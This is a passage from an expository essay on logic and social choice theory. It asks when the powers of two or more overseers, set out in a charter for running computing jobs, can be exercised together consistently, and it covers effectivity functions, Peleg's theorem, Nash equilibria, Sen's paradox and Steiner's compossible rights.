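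The test also applies to standing rules. Suppose B forbids the job whenever the data contain an error, and A permits it whenever the machines are healthy. On most nights the rules would not conflict, but they fail the test because healthy machines and faulty data can occur together. Olszewski and colleagues compare several weaker tests, including one that tries each norm's condition separately and can pass a pair like this.

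The same method can be used to check a charter before anyone has ruled. The permission can be written as "if A has permitted the job, it may run" and the prohibition as "if B has forbidden the job, it must not". Version 1 fails because nothing in it stops A from permitting a job that B forbids. It would pass if B could forbid the job only while the machines were failing and A could permit it only while they were healthy.

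In a cross-coherent set, whatever is obligatory is also strongly permitted, and whatever is strongly permitted is also weakly permitted, leaving aside impossible circumstances. So nothing that an overseer has explicitly permitted is forbidden, and the half of premise 1 needed to derive the contradiction is safe to use. Cross-coherence therefore identifies the charters for which the ordinary logic of permission is safe, and version 1 isn't one of them.

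The test considers permissions one at a time, following von Wright. The usual reason is that Alice may drink and Alice may drive, but it doesn't follow that she may do both together. But this test can miss conflicts. Suppose B requires the operator to keep at least one of two clusters free, and A permits a job on the first cluster and a job on the second. Each permission is compatible with B's rule, so the set passes, yet an operator who relies on both permissions will breach the rule. Hansen has proposed checking obligations against whole groups of permissions, which would catch this case. That test would presumably also fail any traffic code that permits drinking and permits driving but forbids the combination. Which test is better depends on whether a permission is meant to hold regardless of what else the person has done.

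Olszewski and colleagues prove that adding facts or obligations to an incoherent set cannot make it coherent. They suggest reading permissions as exceptions, as when a town forbids parking and then permits it at weekends. Something is then obligatory only if no explicit permission allows the contrary. This reading would let the job run on the night of the data error, but only by ranking every permission above every prohibition, and premise 4 excluded any such ranking.

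### Whether a description is any use to the operator

The obvious objection to all these systems is that an operator who receives two conflicting rulings still doesn't know which to follow. Goble discusses whether conflicts are possible and what follows from them, but he openly sets aside the question of how to choose when neither duty outweighs the other.

Governatori and Mullins think that legal reasoning can't stop there, because a judge generally has to reach a decision. They consider two norms that directly oppose each other, and a third that takes effect only if the act is permitted. For example, the centre might have a rule that the operator must warn the electricity supplier whenever a large job is permitted to run, so someone has to decide whether the job is permitted. The answer could be that running and stopping are both permitted, that neither is, or that the law has a gap. They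 choose the first, so on the night of the cooling failure the operator may either run the job or stop it.

This gives the operator an answer, but it means that neither order bound him, although both were valid, and it seems to depend on wording. Where two duties clash only indirectly, through the facts, Governatori and Mullins hold that both remain in force. They cite an English case from 1990 about a company that planned to use two ships for two contracts. One ship sank, the company could not perform both contracts with the other, and the court made it pay damages on the contract it dropped. If A had said "keep the machines below forty degrees" rather than "stop the job", the clash with B's order would be indirect, and the operator would have two duties instead of a free choice, even though the machines and the failing cooler would be the same.

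Describing the conflict in the shipping case did not help the company decide which contract to perform, but it did establish that both duties stood, so the disappointed customer got compensation. For rules backed by penalties, Robaldo and Pozzato conclude instead that nobody should be punished for a breach that was impossible to avoid. In both cases, someone has to establish afterwards which duties the operator had at the time.

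The better defence of these logics is that they can help the people who write charters. Robaldo and Pozzato want software that finds conflicts in legislation so that lawmakers can remove them, and they complain that almost all the conflict-tolerant systems in Goble's survey represent a conflict as one more consistent formula, without marking it as a conflict. A logic that explodes is even worse for this purpose, because a single conflict makes every act both obligatory and forbidden, and the charter's author can't tell which two clauses to fix. So authors do need a logic that can describe a conflict before they can remove it. But if the conflict is discovered only when both rulings reach the operator, he needs a rule that neither the charter nor any choice of logic supplies.

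## When powers can be exercised together

The author of a charter can find a conflict like the operator's before any overseer has made a ruling, and without choosing a logic of obligation. The method comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. The author lists the possible outcomes and records how far each overseer may narrow that list. The charter is free of such conflicts if at least one outcome always remains, however the overseers use their powers.

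### Rights as limits on the outcome

In 1981 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed treating a right as an entitlement to confine the outcome to a particular set of possibilities. Peleg and Peters (2010), in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms*, describe his rights system as a collection of pairs. Each pair consists of a group, which may have only one member, and a set of outcomes in which the group is legally entitled to have the final outcome fall.

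The standard example comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt, so there are four possible outcomes. If the first person may choose her own shirt, she can limit the outcome to the two in which she wears white or the two in which she wears blue. She cannot pick a single outcome, because she may not choose the other person's shirt.

Overseers' powers, too, are entitlements to sets of outcomes. If the possible outcomes are "run" and "stop", a power to order the job to run is an entitlement to {run}. A veto over one outcome is an entitlement to the set of all the others. The outcomes can also be legal positions. If they are "permitted" and "forbidden", B's power to forbid the job is an entitlement to {forbidden}.

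An effectivity function is a table that lists, for each overseer and each group of overseers, the sets to which they can confine the outcome. The charter provides one such table, and a mechanism, such as a control panel or a voting procedure, provides another. Game theorists describe a mechanism by its game form, which lists the moves open to each party and the outcome of every combination of moves. A group can force a set of outcomes if its members have moves that keep the outcome in that set whatever everyone else does.

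It's often hard to tell from a mechanism's rules which groups can force which outcomes. *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* (2017), a survey, describes a "kingmaker" procedure in which one player chooses which of two others will decide, and that person then picks any outcome. No player can force an outcome alone, and any two can force any outcome, so the three have the same powers as under majority voting, even though the kingmaker looks the most powerful.

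### The representation theorem

A mechanism carries out a charter exactly when its table matches the charter's, meaning that each party can force everything the charter entitles it to and nothing more. Whether such a mechanism exists depends on two properties of the charter's table, E, where E(S) is the collection of sets that group S can force.

- E is monotonic if a group that can force a set can also force every larger set that contains it. An overseer that can have the job stopped can trivially have it "stopped or moved".
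- E is superadditive if two groups with no member in common can always force together what each can force alone. In symbols, if S ∩ T = ∅, X ∈ E(S) and Y ∈ E(T), then X ∩ Y ∈ E(S ∪ T).

Some outcome always occurs, so no group can force the empty set. Superadditivity therefore fails whenever two separate groups have powers with no outcome in common.

In *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (1998), Peleg proves that a game form exists that gives every party exactly its chartered powers if and only if the charter's effectivity function is monotonic and superadditive. In 1983, Hervé Moulin had already published a proof for finite lists of outcomes. Both results assume that all the parties together can bring about any outcome on the list.

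One direction of the proof starts from an arbitrary mechanism. If A has a move that keeps the result in X, the same move keeps it in every set that contains X, so the mechanism's table is monotonic. Now suppose A has a move that guarantees X and B has a move that guarantees Y, each regardless of what the others do. If they make these moves together, the result must lie in both X and Y. So X and Y have an outcome in common, and A and B can jointly force the result into the overlap. The same argument works for groups.

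For the other direction, Peleg constructs a mechanism from the table. With n parties, it works like this:

1. Each party submits a form with three entries. The first names a group that the party belongs to and a set which that group can force under the charter. The second is a number from 1 to n. The third is a rule for picking one outcome out of any set.
2. A group's claim counts only if all its members have named that same group and that same set.
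3. The result must lie in every set whose claim counts.
4. The sum of the numbers, divided by n, leaves a remainder that selects one party. That party's rule picks the result from whatever outcomes remain.

Step 3 never leaves an empty set. Each party names only one group, so the groups with successful claims have no members in common, and superadditivity guarantees that their sets overlap. Every group can also exercise its chartered powers by having its members submit matching claims.

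We still have to show that no group gets more power than the charter gives it. Suppose the charter does not let group S force a set C. Whatever S's members submit, the outsiders can all name their own group and the set of all outcomes, a claim that excludes nothing. The remaining outcomes then depend only on claims by members of S, so by superadditivity they form a set that S can force. That set must contain an outcome outside C, because otherwise monotonicity would let S force C too. One outsider can choose its number so that the remainder selects that outsider, whose rule can then pick the outcome outside C.

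Most charters that pass the test have a much simpler mechanism than this one, which nobody would install in a computing centre. The logician Marc Pauly later based his coalition logic, a logic of what groups can bring about, on a similar characterisation. His version had a gap for infinite lists of outcomes, which doesn't affect a charter with a finite list. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (Kroupa and Teheux, 2014) shows how to close the gap using Peleg's theorem.

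### The four versions

The table below applies the test to the four charters for A and B. It shows only the smallest sets that matter, since larger sets are less likely to conflict. In versions 3 and 4, "A on" stands for the set of two outcomes in which A is on, and the other entries work the same way.

| Version | A can force | B can force | Powers with no common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Either may order the job to run or stop | {run}, {stop} | {run}, {stop} | {run} and {stop} |
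| 2. Either may only stop the job | {stop} | {stop} | None |
| 3. Each decides the other's status | B on, B off | A on, A off | None |
| 4. As version 3, but each may restore itself | B on, B off, A on | A on, A off, B on | A on and A off; B on and B off |

Version 1 fails because A can force {run}, B can force {stop}, and no outcome belongs to both sets.

Version 2 passes because both overseers have the same power, and a set always overlaps with itself. Each overseer has a stop button, and the job runs only if neither presses it.

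Version 3 passes too, although it may look more dangerous. Each outcome has two coordinates, A's status and B's status, and each overseer controls one of them:

| | B rules that A is on | B rules that A is off |
|---|---|---|
| A rules that B is on | Both on | Only B on |
| A rules that B is off | Only A on | Both off |

Each pair of rulings is satisfied by exactly one outcome. This is Gibbard's shirt example, except that each person chooses the other's shirt instead of their own, which doesn't affect whether the powers can be exercised together. Both overseers may end up off, which could be a disaster for the centre, but that outcome still respects both rulings.

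Version 4 fails because A can force "A on" while B can force "A off", and the same conflict arises over B's status. A can restore itself and switch B off, leaving only A on, while B can do the same to leave only B on. Both overseers can have a say over A's status without this conflict. If either could switch A off and neither could restore it alone, they would share a veto, as in version 2.

In general, shared vetoes and crossed control are consistent, but opposed final decisions on the same matter are not. *Beyond Ability* (Wang 2026) gives a short proof that such decisions conflict. If one side can force X and the other can force the complement of X, superadditivity would let them jointly force the empty set, which is impossible. The paper also distinguishes four positions a party can have on a yes-or-no question, in which it can force only yes, only no, either or neither. A party that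 can force either answer has "full control", and everyone else together can then force neither. Version 1 is inconsistent because it gives both overseers full control.

Two overseers can divide power over a yes-or-no question in sixteen ways, nine of which pass the test. In seven of these, at least one overseer has no power of its own over the question. In the other two, both overseers have the same one-sided power, either to stop the job or to make it run. So two overseers can each have independent power over a single yes-or-no question only if it is the same one-sided power.

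### Three or more overseers

With more than two overseers, checking powers in pairs isn't enough. Suppose a job must run tonight on one of three clusters, and each of three overseers may rule out a different one:

- A can force {2, 3}, by ruling out cluster 1.
- B can force {1, 3}, by ruling out cluster 2.
- C can force {1, 2}, by ruling out cluster 3.

Any two of these sets overlap, but no cluster belongs to all three. Gärdenfors required only that separate groups never have powers with no outcome in common, a condition called coherence. This charter meets that condition if it gives pairs of overseers no further powers. Superadditivity, a stricter condition, implies that A and B can jointly force {3}, which conflicts with C's power to rule out cluster 3. With a fourth cluster, three strikes would always leave at least one, so the charter would pass.

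If a charter gives powers only to individual overseers, the test is whether every combination of one power per overseer leaves at least one possible outcome. Ten overseers with three powers each have 59,049 combinations, which a computer can check easily but a lawyer could not realistically check by hand.

*Consistent rights on property spaces* (Kretz 2021) gives a quicker test that also covers groups with members in common. A combination of properties is "critical" if they cannot all hold together but any smaller selection of them can. The rights are consistent if and only if, whenever each property in a critical combination has a group with the right to it, those groups all share at least one member. "The job runs" and "the job stops" form a critical combination. A committee of three that decides by majority can consistently hold the rights to both, because any two majorities share a member,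 who cannot vote both ways.

Majorities work less well with the three clusters. Suppose A and B together can rule out cluster 1, B and C can rule out cluster 2, and A and C can rule out cluster 3. Any two of these pairs share a member, but no overseer belongs to all three. If A wants cluster 2, B wants cluster 3 and C wants cluster 1, and each votes against the other two, every cluster is ruled out by two votes. Checking for superadditivity doesn't reveal this problem, because the condition applies only to groups with no members in common. The problem doesn't arise in Peleg's mechanism, because each party can join only one group's claim at a time. A centre whose overseers can vote in several groups at once should use Kretz's condition.

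### Moving second as an extra power

A procedure can also change the parties' powers even if the charter stays the same. Peleg shows this with the shirts. If both people choose at the same moment, the procedure matches the charter exactly. But if the second person sees the first person's shirt before choosing his own, he has four strategies: always white, always blue, the same colour as hers, or the other colour. The last two give him powers that the charter did not, because he can now force the shirts to match or force them to differ.

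The first person can still force everything she could force before, but now the second person can decide alone whether the shirts match, which nobody could do before. This is a general feature of taking turns. In the terms of *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (2017), game forms in which players move one after another are "tight", meaning that for any group of players and any set of outcomes, either the group can force the result into the set or the remaining players can keep it out.

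Version 3 has the same structure as the shirts. Suppose both rulings take effect at dawn, but B sees A's ruling at midnight and may answer it. B can then adopt the rule "A will be on if and only if A leaves me on". This confines the outcome to "both on" or "both off", so B can guarantee that the two overseers share the same fate. Under the charter B was entitled only to decide A's status, but in practice B can now use that decision as a threat. (If a ruling took effect at once, A could switch B off before B replied, and the advantage would lie with whoever moved first.)

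In version 2, by contrast, the order makes no difference. Seeing that A has not pressed its stop button gives B no new power, because B could already stop the job and still cannot make it run if A objects. This is a practical reason to prefer shared vetoes when rulings may arrive at different times. With crossed control, the centre needs something like sealed rulings that it opens together.

An overseer's charter usually limits its powers as well as granting them. Peleg's requirement that each overseer have exactly the powers it was promised protects both the grants and the limits. Requiring only that each overseer keep its promised powers could let it gain others that the charter was meant to withhold.

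A rule that the later order prevails changes version 1 even more. It gives full control to the overseer that issues the last order and leaves the other unable to force anything. The charter then passes the test, but only because the two overseers are no longer equal.

### Why abilities cannot conflict in this way

The theorem's short direction applies to any mechanism, including one that nobody designed. The powers that overseers actually have, meaning the outcomes they can bring about regardless of what the others do, always pass the test, and only a table of authority can fail it.

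Rong and Ding's STIT logic assumes that agents are independent, so two agents can never guarantee outcomes that exclude each other. In *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022), each agent's options divide the possible histories at a given moment into separate sets, and by choosing an option the agent confines history to one of them. Independence means that any option of one agent overlaps with any option of another, so no agent's choice can deprive another of an option at the same moment. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, use the name "independence of agents" for the axiom of coalition logic that corresponds to superadditivity.

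Suppose an engineer tries to build version 1 as a control panel on which each overseer has a "run" button and a "stop" button. A presses "run" and B presses "stop". If the job runs, B didn't have the power to stop it, and if the job stops, A didn't have the power to make it run. If the panel tossed a coin to decide, neither overseer would have the power described in the charter. No mechanism can carry out the division of powers that the charter describes. The operator who receives conflicting orders is in the same position, and whatever he does will show that at least one overseer had less power than the charter stated.

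Li and Ju argue that independence is too strong an assumption for logics of ability in general. In one of their examples, two people are in a room with one chair. Either can sit down, but not both at once. They take two more examples from Sergot, one of which involves two people and a doorway too narrow for both. In such cases, whether an action is available to one person depends on what someone else is doing at the same time.

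A common reply is that the basic actions are attempts, and that two people can always try to sit in the chair at the same time. According to *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024), Sergot himself accepts that independence holds for attempts. Li and Ju object that this trivialises the idea of availability by making every combination of actions available, when it makes sense to say that the two people cannot sit at the same time. They add that the result of two attempts may be undetermined, since nobody can say in advance who will get the chair.

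The reply works better for overseers than for chairs, because issuing an order is already a kind of attempt, and A's order does not normally prevent B from issuing one. The definition of forcing also requires a guarantee "whatever everyone else does". Neither person can guarantee that he will sit, because the other might take the chair, so the example does not show two people with incompatible guarantees.

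Version 1 can be read more charitably, as letting each overseer decide about the job provided the other doesn't object. These conditional powers are consistent, but they leave the charter incomplete, because it doesn't settle what happens on nights when both overseers rule and disagree, which were the only nights the operator needed help.

### What the test takes as given

Whether two powers can be exercised together depends on which outcomes are listed. If A can only clear the overheating machines, and the centre has spand spare machines, the outcomes are "run here", "run on the spares" and "stop". A can force {run on the spares, stop} and B can force {run here, run on the spares}. Both sets include "run on the spares", so A and B can both exercise their powers. If the list had only "run" and "stop", the same powers would seem incompatible. An author should therefore list the outcomes before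 defining the powers, in enough detail to show what each overseer needs to control.

The model also assumes that a party's powers do not depend on who else is present. Peleg mentions a taxi driver who may smoke when alone in his car but whose passengers can stop him by objecting. Adding passengers to the group removes an option that the driver had alone, which cannot happen in a superadditive table. Peleg considers such conflicts marginal and sets them aside, but they are central in a charter for overseers, because one overseer's power often exists to limit another's. Whoever writes the charter can usually handle them by including the condition in the power, so that the driver may smoke only if no passenger objects.

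Finally, the theorem covers only fixed powers that the parties use once, at the same time. Peleg notes that constitutions change through their own procedures, but he does not study how. Coalition logic can handle changing powers to some extent because it gives each state of affairs its own effectivity function, so an author can retest the charter after every possible round of rulings. For version 3, this means a separate table for each combination of overseers that are on or off. All of these tables pass the test, including the one for the state in which both overseers are off and nobody has the authority to restore them.

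## Consistent powers without a stable or efficient outcome

A charter that passes the test for joint exercise can still work badly, because the test doesn't account for what the overseers want. Depending on their preferences, there may be no pair of rulings that both would keep, or they may get stuck with one result when both would prefer another that is available. Economists first encountered these problems in the theory of individual rights, where they arose partly from how economists defined a right.

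### Rights over pairs of outcomes

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even minimal respect for personal liberty can conflict with unanimous preferences. On his definition, a person with a right is decisive over at least one pair of outcomes, which should differ only in her private affairs. If she prefers one outcome in the pair, society must not choose the other when her preferred one is available.

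Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, retell Sen's example of a single copy of a book. An enthusiast thinks the book is excellent and would most like a prude to read it. The prude thinks it is terrible but would rather read it himself than let the enthusiast have it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | The prude reads it | The enthusiast reads it | Nobody reads it |
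| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The enthusiast reads it |

The enthusiast would rather read the book than leave it unread, so her right excludes "nobody reads it". The prude would rather leave it unread than read it, so his right excludes "the prude reads it". That leaves only "the enthusiast reads it". But both would prefer the prude to read it, and the Pareto principle excludes any outcome when everyone prefers another available one, so no outcome remains.

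In 1974 Gibbard found a conflict that doesn't need the Pareto principle. Call the two people in his shirt example Ann and Ben. Ann wants their shirts to match, and Ben wants them to differ. Their full rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Ann: both white, both blue, Ann white and Ben blue, Ann blue and Ben white.
- Ben: Ann white and Ben blue, Ann blue and Ben white, both white, both blue.

Ann and Ben are each decisive over pairs of outcomes that differ only in their own shirt. If both wear white, Ben would rather wear blue, so his right excludes that outcome. If Ann wears white and Ben wears blue, Ann would rather wear blue. If both wear blue, Ben would rather wear white. If Ann wears blue and Ben wears white, Ann would rather wear white. Their rights therefore exclude all four outcomes.

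Gibbard also proposed a repair, which *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) describes as a reformulation of the principle of liberalism. Roughly, people waive a right when insisting on it would leave them worse off in the end. The prude would read the book himself, because if he refused, the enthusiast would read it.

### Rights as moves

In real life, Ann's and Ben's rights don't seem incompatible, since each just chooses a shirt and puts it on. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) used this example, with the same preferences, to argue that Sen's definition was wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben know nothing about each other's preferences, and each chooses the shirt whose worst possible outcome is less bad. For each of them, the worst outcome of wearing white is their third choice and the worst outcome of wearing blue is their last, so both wear white. Ben would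 have preferred to wear blue next to Ann's white, so the outcome violates his right as Sen defines it, even though he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered.

If both had been optimists, each would have chosen the shirt that could lead to their favourite outcome, so Ann would have worn white and Ben blue. The outcome differs even though the preferences are the same, but neither case infringes anyone's right to choose a shirt. Gaertner and colleagues therefore defined rights through game forms, in which a right consists of the moves its holder may make and limits on what others may do in response.

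Pattanaik and Xu trace the difficulty to the range of cases that Sen's condition covers. If Ann owns only a white shirt and Ben knows it, his preference between "both white" and "Ann white, Ben blue" settles the outcome. The condition fails when it gives him the same control over that pair even though Ann can still choose her own shirt.

Sen answered in 1992 that the game-form definition leaves open the important question of which moves people may make. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2006), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, quote his warning: "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'." Someone has to decide which moves to allow, and Sen thought the connection with outcomes would reappear in that decision.

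Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate the problem with a smoker and a non-smoker in a railway compartment. One set of rules lets the smoker smoke and the non-smoker leave. Another lets the smoker smoke only with the non-smoker's permission. The non-smoker most wants to stay in clean air, but would rather leave than sit in smoke. Under the first rules the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves, and under the second nobody smokes. Both sets of rules give each passenger choices, so the railway company needs another basis for deciding between them, and an obvious one is the outcome each produces.

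Sen also complained that the procedural view rules out trading one violation of rights against another. Sugden (1993), in *Rights*, replies that there are good reasons to rule this out if rights matter because people could agree to them as terms of a contract.

Moves are the better guide to whether an overseer got what a charter promised it. If B validly permits a job and dislikes what follows, nobody has infringed B's power. But Sen's answer applies to the person who writes the charter. The usual reason to give both overseers a stop button and neither a run button is that wrongly running a job does more harm than wrongly stopping one.

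A list of moves can also omit the reasons for which an agent may make them. Pattanaik and Xu point out that an employer may be free to dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. Similarly, the centre might want A to switch B off because B is malfunctioning, but not because B opposes A's plans. The move is the same in both cases, so the charter has to mention reasons as well.

### The shirt cycle in version 3

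The same cycle can arise in version 3, where each overseer decides the other's status. Suppose A thinks a lone overseer is dangerous because nobody checks it, so A wants both overseers on or both off. B thinks that two overseers get in each other's way and that having none is reckless, so B wants exactly one on.

| Result | Who would change its ruling | New ruling | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
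| Both on | B | A is off | Only B on |
| Only B on | A | B is off | Both off |
| Both off | B | A is on | Only A on |
| Only A on | A | B is on | Both on |

The overseers rule simultaneously, so they don't go through this cycle in turn. But whatever pair of rulings they make, one of them would have done better by ruling differently. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own, and a pure strategy is one that leaves nothing to chance.

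A cleverer control panel would not help. Peleg proves that no game form with exactly the powers in the shirt example has a pure equilibrium when one person wants to match and the other to differ. The proof carries over to the overseers:

1. Suppose some game form has an equilibrium that leaves both overseers on or both off.
2. Hold A's move fixed. If every reply by B also left them both on or both off, A's move alone would guarantee that they match.
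3. The charter gives A no such power, since A may decide only B's status.
4. So B has a reply that leaves exactly one overseer on. B prefers that result, so the supposed equilibrium isn't one.

If the supposed equilibrium leaves exactly one overseer on, the same argument shows that A has a reply that makes them match.

Letting B see A's ruling before replying would produce an equilibrium, but only by giving B the extra power that comes with moving second.

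Every pair of rulings has a result, so the lack of an equilibrium isn't a contradiction, and Peleg does not regard it as a paradox. In practice, though, nobody can predict the result from the charter and the overseers' aims, and each overseer has a reason to guess the other's ruling and conceal its own.

### Charters that always have an equilibrium

*Nash Consistent Representation of Constitutions* (Peleg, Peters and Storcken, 2001) characterises the charters that can guarantee an equilibrium whatever the parties prefer. Its condition uses a second table, the polar of the effectivity function. The effectivity function lists the sets of outcomes that each party can force, while the polar lists, for each party, the sets that everyone else, acting together, cannot keep the result out of.

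The difference is easiest to see from A's side of version 3:

| Set of outcomes | Can A force it? | Can B keep the result out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| B on | Yes | No |
| B off | Yes | No |
| Both on or both off | No | No |
| Exactly one on | No | No |
| A on | No | Yes |
| A off | No | Yes |

The first four sets belong to A's polar. A could reach any of them if it knew B's ruling in advance, but can force only the first two without knowing it. In symbols, with E*(i) for the polar of party i,

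E*(i) = {X : X ∩ Y ≠ ∅ for every Y that the others can force}

The charter meets the condition if every choice of one set from each party's polar gives sets with at least one outcome in common. Version 3 fails because A's polar contains "both on or both off", B's contains "exactly one on", and these two sets share no outcome.

The reason a charter must meet this condition is fairly simple. Suppose each party prefers every outcome in its chosen set to every outcome outside it. At an equilibrium, the other parties' moves leave party i a range of possible outcomes. The others can force the outcome into that range, so by the definition of the polar, the range includes an outcome in i's chosen set. If the equilibrium outcome were outside that set, i could gain by changing its move. The equilibrium outcome must therefore lie in every party's chosen set. Proving that the condition is also sufficient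 is much more technical.

Version 2 passes. B can force the job to stop, so every set in A's polar must include "stop", and the same holds for B's polar. *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* gives a similar example in which a woman may marry either of two men, and everyone has the right to remain single. It passes because any two of the three people can ensure that the woman stays single, so that outcome is in every set of every polar.

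This suggests that a charter can be stable if it includes a fallback that the other parties can always impose on any one party. Version 3 would pass if either overseer could insist that both stay on. But then neither could switch the other off without its consent, which would defeat much of the purpose of having them oversee each other.

### Equilibria that nobody wants

A stable result can still be bad for everyone. Suppose that in version 2 both overseers want the job to run:

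| | B presses stop | B does not press |
|---|---|---|
| A presses stop | Job stops | Job stops |
| A does not press | Job stops | Job runs |

There are two equilibria. In the first, neither overseer presses stop and the job runs. In the second, both press stop, and neither can get the job running alone because the other's stop order would still stand. The second equilibrium is inefficient, meaning that another outcome would be better for everyone.

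An overseer that wants the job to run has no reason to press stop, since pressing cannot help it and does harm if the other overseer hasn't pressed. The bad equilibrium is therefore unlikely on a panel that resets every night. Standing orders are a more serious worry. Suppose both overseers put a hold on the job after the cooling failure, and an engineer then repairs the unit. Lifting one hold achieves nothing while the other remains. If lifting a hold takes an hour of paperwork, each overseer does best to leave its own in place as long as it expects the other to do the same.

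A charter's author might want to rule out bad equilibria altogether. According to *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms*, a charter has a game form that always has an equilibrium, and never an inefficient one, if and only if it meets three requirements:

- The effectivity function is monotonic and superadditive, as in the test for joint exercise.
- The polar condition holds.
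- Two groups with no member in common can never veto the same outcome.

The stop buttons show why the last requirement is necessary. Suppose two separate groups can each exclude x, and everyone likes x best and likes all the other outcomes equally. If both groups exclude x, nobody can bring it back alone, because at least one group's veto will remain. So nobody can gain by changing only their own move, even though everyone would be better off with x.

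The survey proves that these requirements let at most one party have the power to exclude outcomes on its own, which leaves almost no room for independent overseers. Suppose A can exclude y and B can exclude x. The two outcomes must be different, because A and B may not veto the same one. Since B can exclude x, no group without B may exclude it, so {x} is in B's polar. By the same reasoning, {y} is in A's polar. These sets have no outcome in common, so the charter fails the polar condition.

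Sen's conflict thus returns even when rights are defined as the moves each party may make. Suzumura and Yoshihara note that the game-form definitions were never presented as a way to remove it. The "kingmaker" procedure, in which one party chooses which of two others will decide, does meet all three requirements. At any equilibrium the chosen party gets its favourite outcome, so no alternative can be better for everyone. However, no party in that procedure can rule out any outcome on its own.

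Version 3 also has a shared veto, though it is less obvious than the one in version 2. Either overseer can prevent "both on" by switching the other off. Suppose each overseer ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as only itself on, both on, both off, and only the other on. Whatever B decides, A does better by switching B off, and the same is true for B. Both end up off, although both would have preferred the outcome with both on. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and here this outcome is the only equilibrium.

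An author who keeps two independent overseers must accept a weaker guarantee. According to the survey, for any charter that passes the first two requirements, some game form has an efficient equilibrium at least as good for everyone as any inefficient one. Version 2 has this property because the overseers can reach the better equilibrium by leaving both buttons alone.

Version 2 also errs only toward stopping. The job may stop when both overseers want it to run, but at an equilibrium it never runs when either wants it stopped, because that overseer would press its button. This tradeoff is reasonable if losing a night does little harm and ruining a machine does a great deal. In a hospital, where stopping a machine may be the more dangerous error, the same arrangement could be a poor choice.

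### Leaving the ruling to chance

Peleg first addresses the missing equilibrium by allowing mixed strategies, in which a party chooses its move at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose that in version 3, A wants only for the two overseers to have the same status, and B wants only for their statuses to differ. If each tosses a fair coin to decide the other's status, neither can improve its chances by doing anything else, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

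Both overseers are then switched off on one night in four, with nobody left to restore them. Random rulings also suit an overseer badly because it normally has to give reasons for its decisions. A coin toss is a strange reason to switch off a colleague, though it may be a sensible way to choose which jobs to inspect.

The mechanism can randomise instead of the overseers. The survey describes a result by Peleg and Shmuel Zamir for parties with incomplete information about one another. The parties report their preferences and private information, and a lottery based on the reports selects the outcome. For any charter that passes the test for joint exercise, and for any given beliefs and utilities, some procedure of this kind preserves the chartered powers and has an equilibrium in which no party randomises. The overseers must still accept an outcome that may depend on chance.

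If lotteries are unacceptable, Peleg suggests changing the charter instead. For version 3, that might mean giving one overseer the final say on whether both should be on.

### What the overseers can settle by talking

Talking helps much more in version 2. If both overseers want the job to run, they can agree to lift their holds, and neither has a reason to break the agreement. The result is a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of parties can change its moves so that all its members gain. The bad equilibrium is not strong, because both overseers gain if they change their moves together. Version 2 always has a strong equilibrium, whatever the overseers want, so the shared veto does little harm if they can talk freely and lift their holds at the same time.

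The survey gives another procedure that works well when the participants can talk to each other. Suppose A and B must choose one of three clusters. A strikes out the one it likes least, B strikes out the one it likes less of the remaining two, and the job runs on the one left. No change of strikes can make every overseer that takes part in it better off, because a rejected cluster can come back only if the overseer that struck it out changes its strike, and that overseer likes it less than the current result. The procedure works for any number of overseers if there is one more cluster than overseers.

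With three or more overseers, talking can also upset an arrangement that was stable before. Suppose A, B and C use the kingmaker procedure to choose a cluster, with these rankings:

- A: 1, 2, 3
- B: 2, 3, 1
- C: 3, 1, 2

Any two overseers can force any result. B and C both prefer cluster 3 to cluster 1, A and B both prefer cluster 2 to cluster 3, and A and C both prefer cluster 1 to cluster 2. The procedure has equilibria in which no single overseer can gain by changing its action, but some pair can always force a result they both prefer.

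The overseers cannot settle the matching dispute in version 3 by talking, because any result they agree on gives one of them a reason to break the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, both would gain from an agreement to stay on, since they prefer that to both being off. But a promise isn't enough, because each still does better by switching the other off. Someone would need the authority to enforce the agreement against both overseers, and version 3 gives nobody that authority.

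## Giving each overseer a separate domain

The second premise of the five-premise argument is that both powers apply to the same act. Whoever writes a charter can make this premise false by giving each overseer a domain, meaning a set of matters on which no other overseer may rule. Neighbours who separate their land with a fence rely on the same idea. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner argued that rights can be consistent only if each person has a separate domain.

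### Why Steiner's rights are all property rights

Steiner's argument in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) has roughly five steps:

1. People need rights when they get in each other's way and cannot settle the matter by comparing the merits of their ends.
2. A set of rights that both permits and forbids the same act settles nothing, so nobody can put it into effect.
3. A particular act has physical components: certain bodies and things, at certain places and times. Two acts exclude each other if they need the same component.
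4. Rights are therefore consistent if and only if the acts they cover have separate components.
5. Titles to physical things for stated periods keep the components separate, because no two people hold the same thing at the same time.

On this view every genuine right is a property right, in a wide sense that starts with each person's ownership of his own body.

Steiner calls consistent rights "compossible". *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996) explains that, by his standard, the holders must be unable to make their rights conflict even if they try, so it isn't enough that considerate people can avoid clashes. For overseers, this is the test for joint exercise, which also covers every combination of rulings, however hostile.

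The third step is the most important. We usually describe a duty by its purpose, but a nurse's duty to make a patient comfortable could require almost anything, so nobody can tell in advance what it will conflict with. Steiner treats such a description as shorthand for a list of physical acts, such as helping the patient to sit up when he asks and giving him a pillow. We need the list to know which things the duty will use and when.

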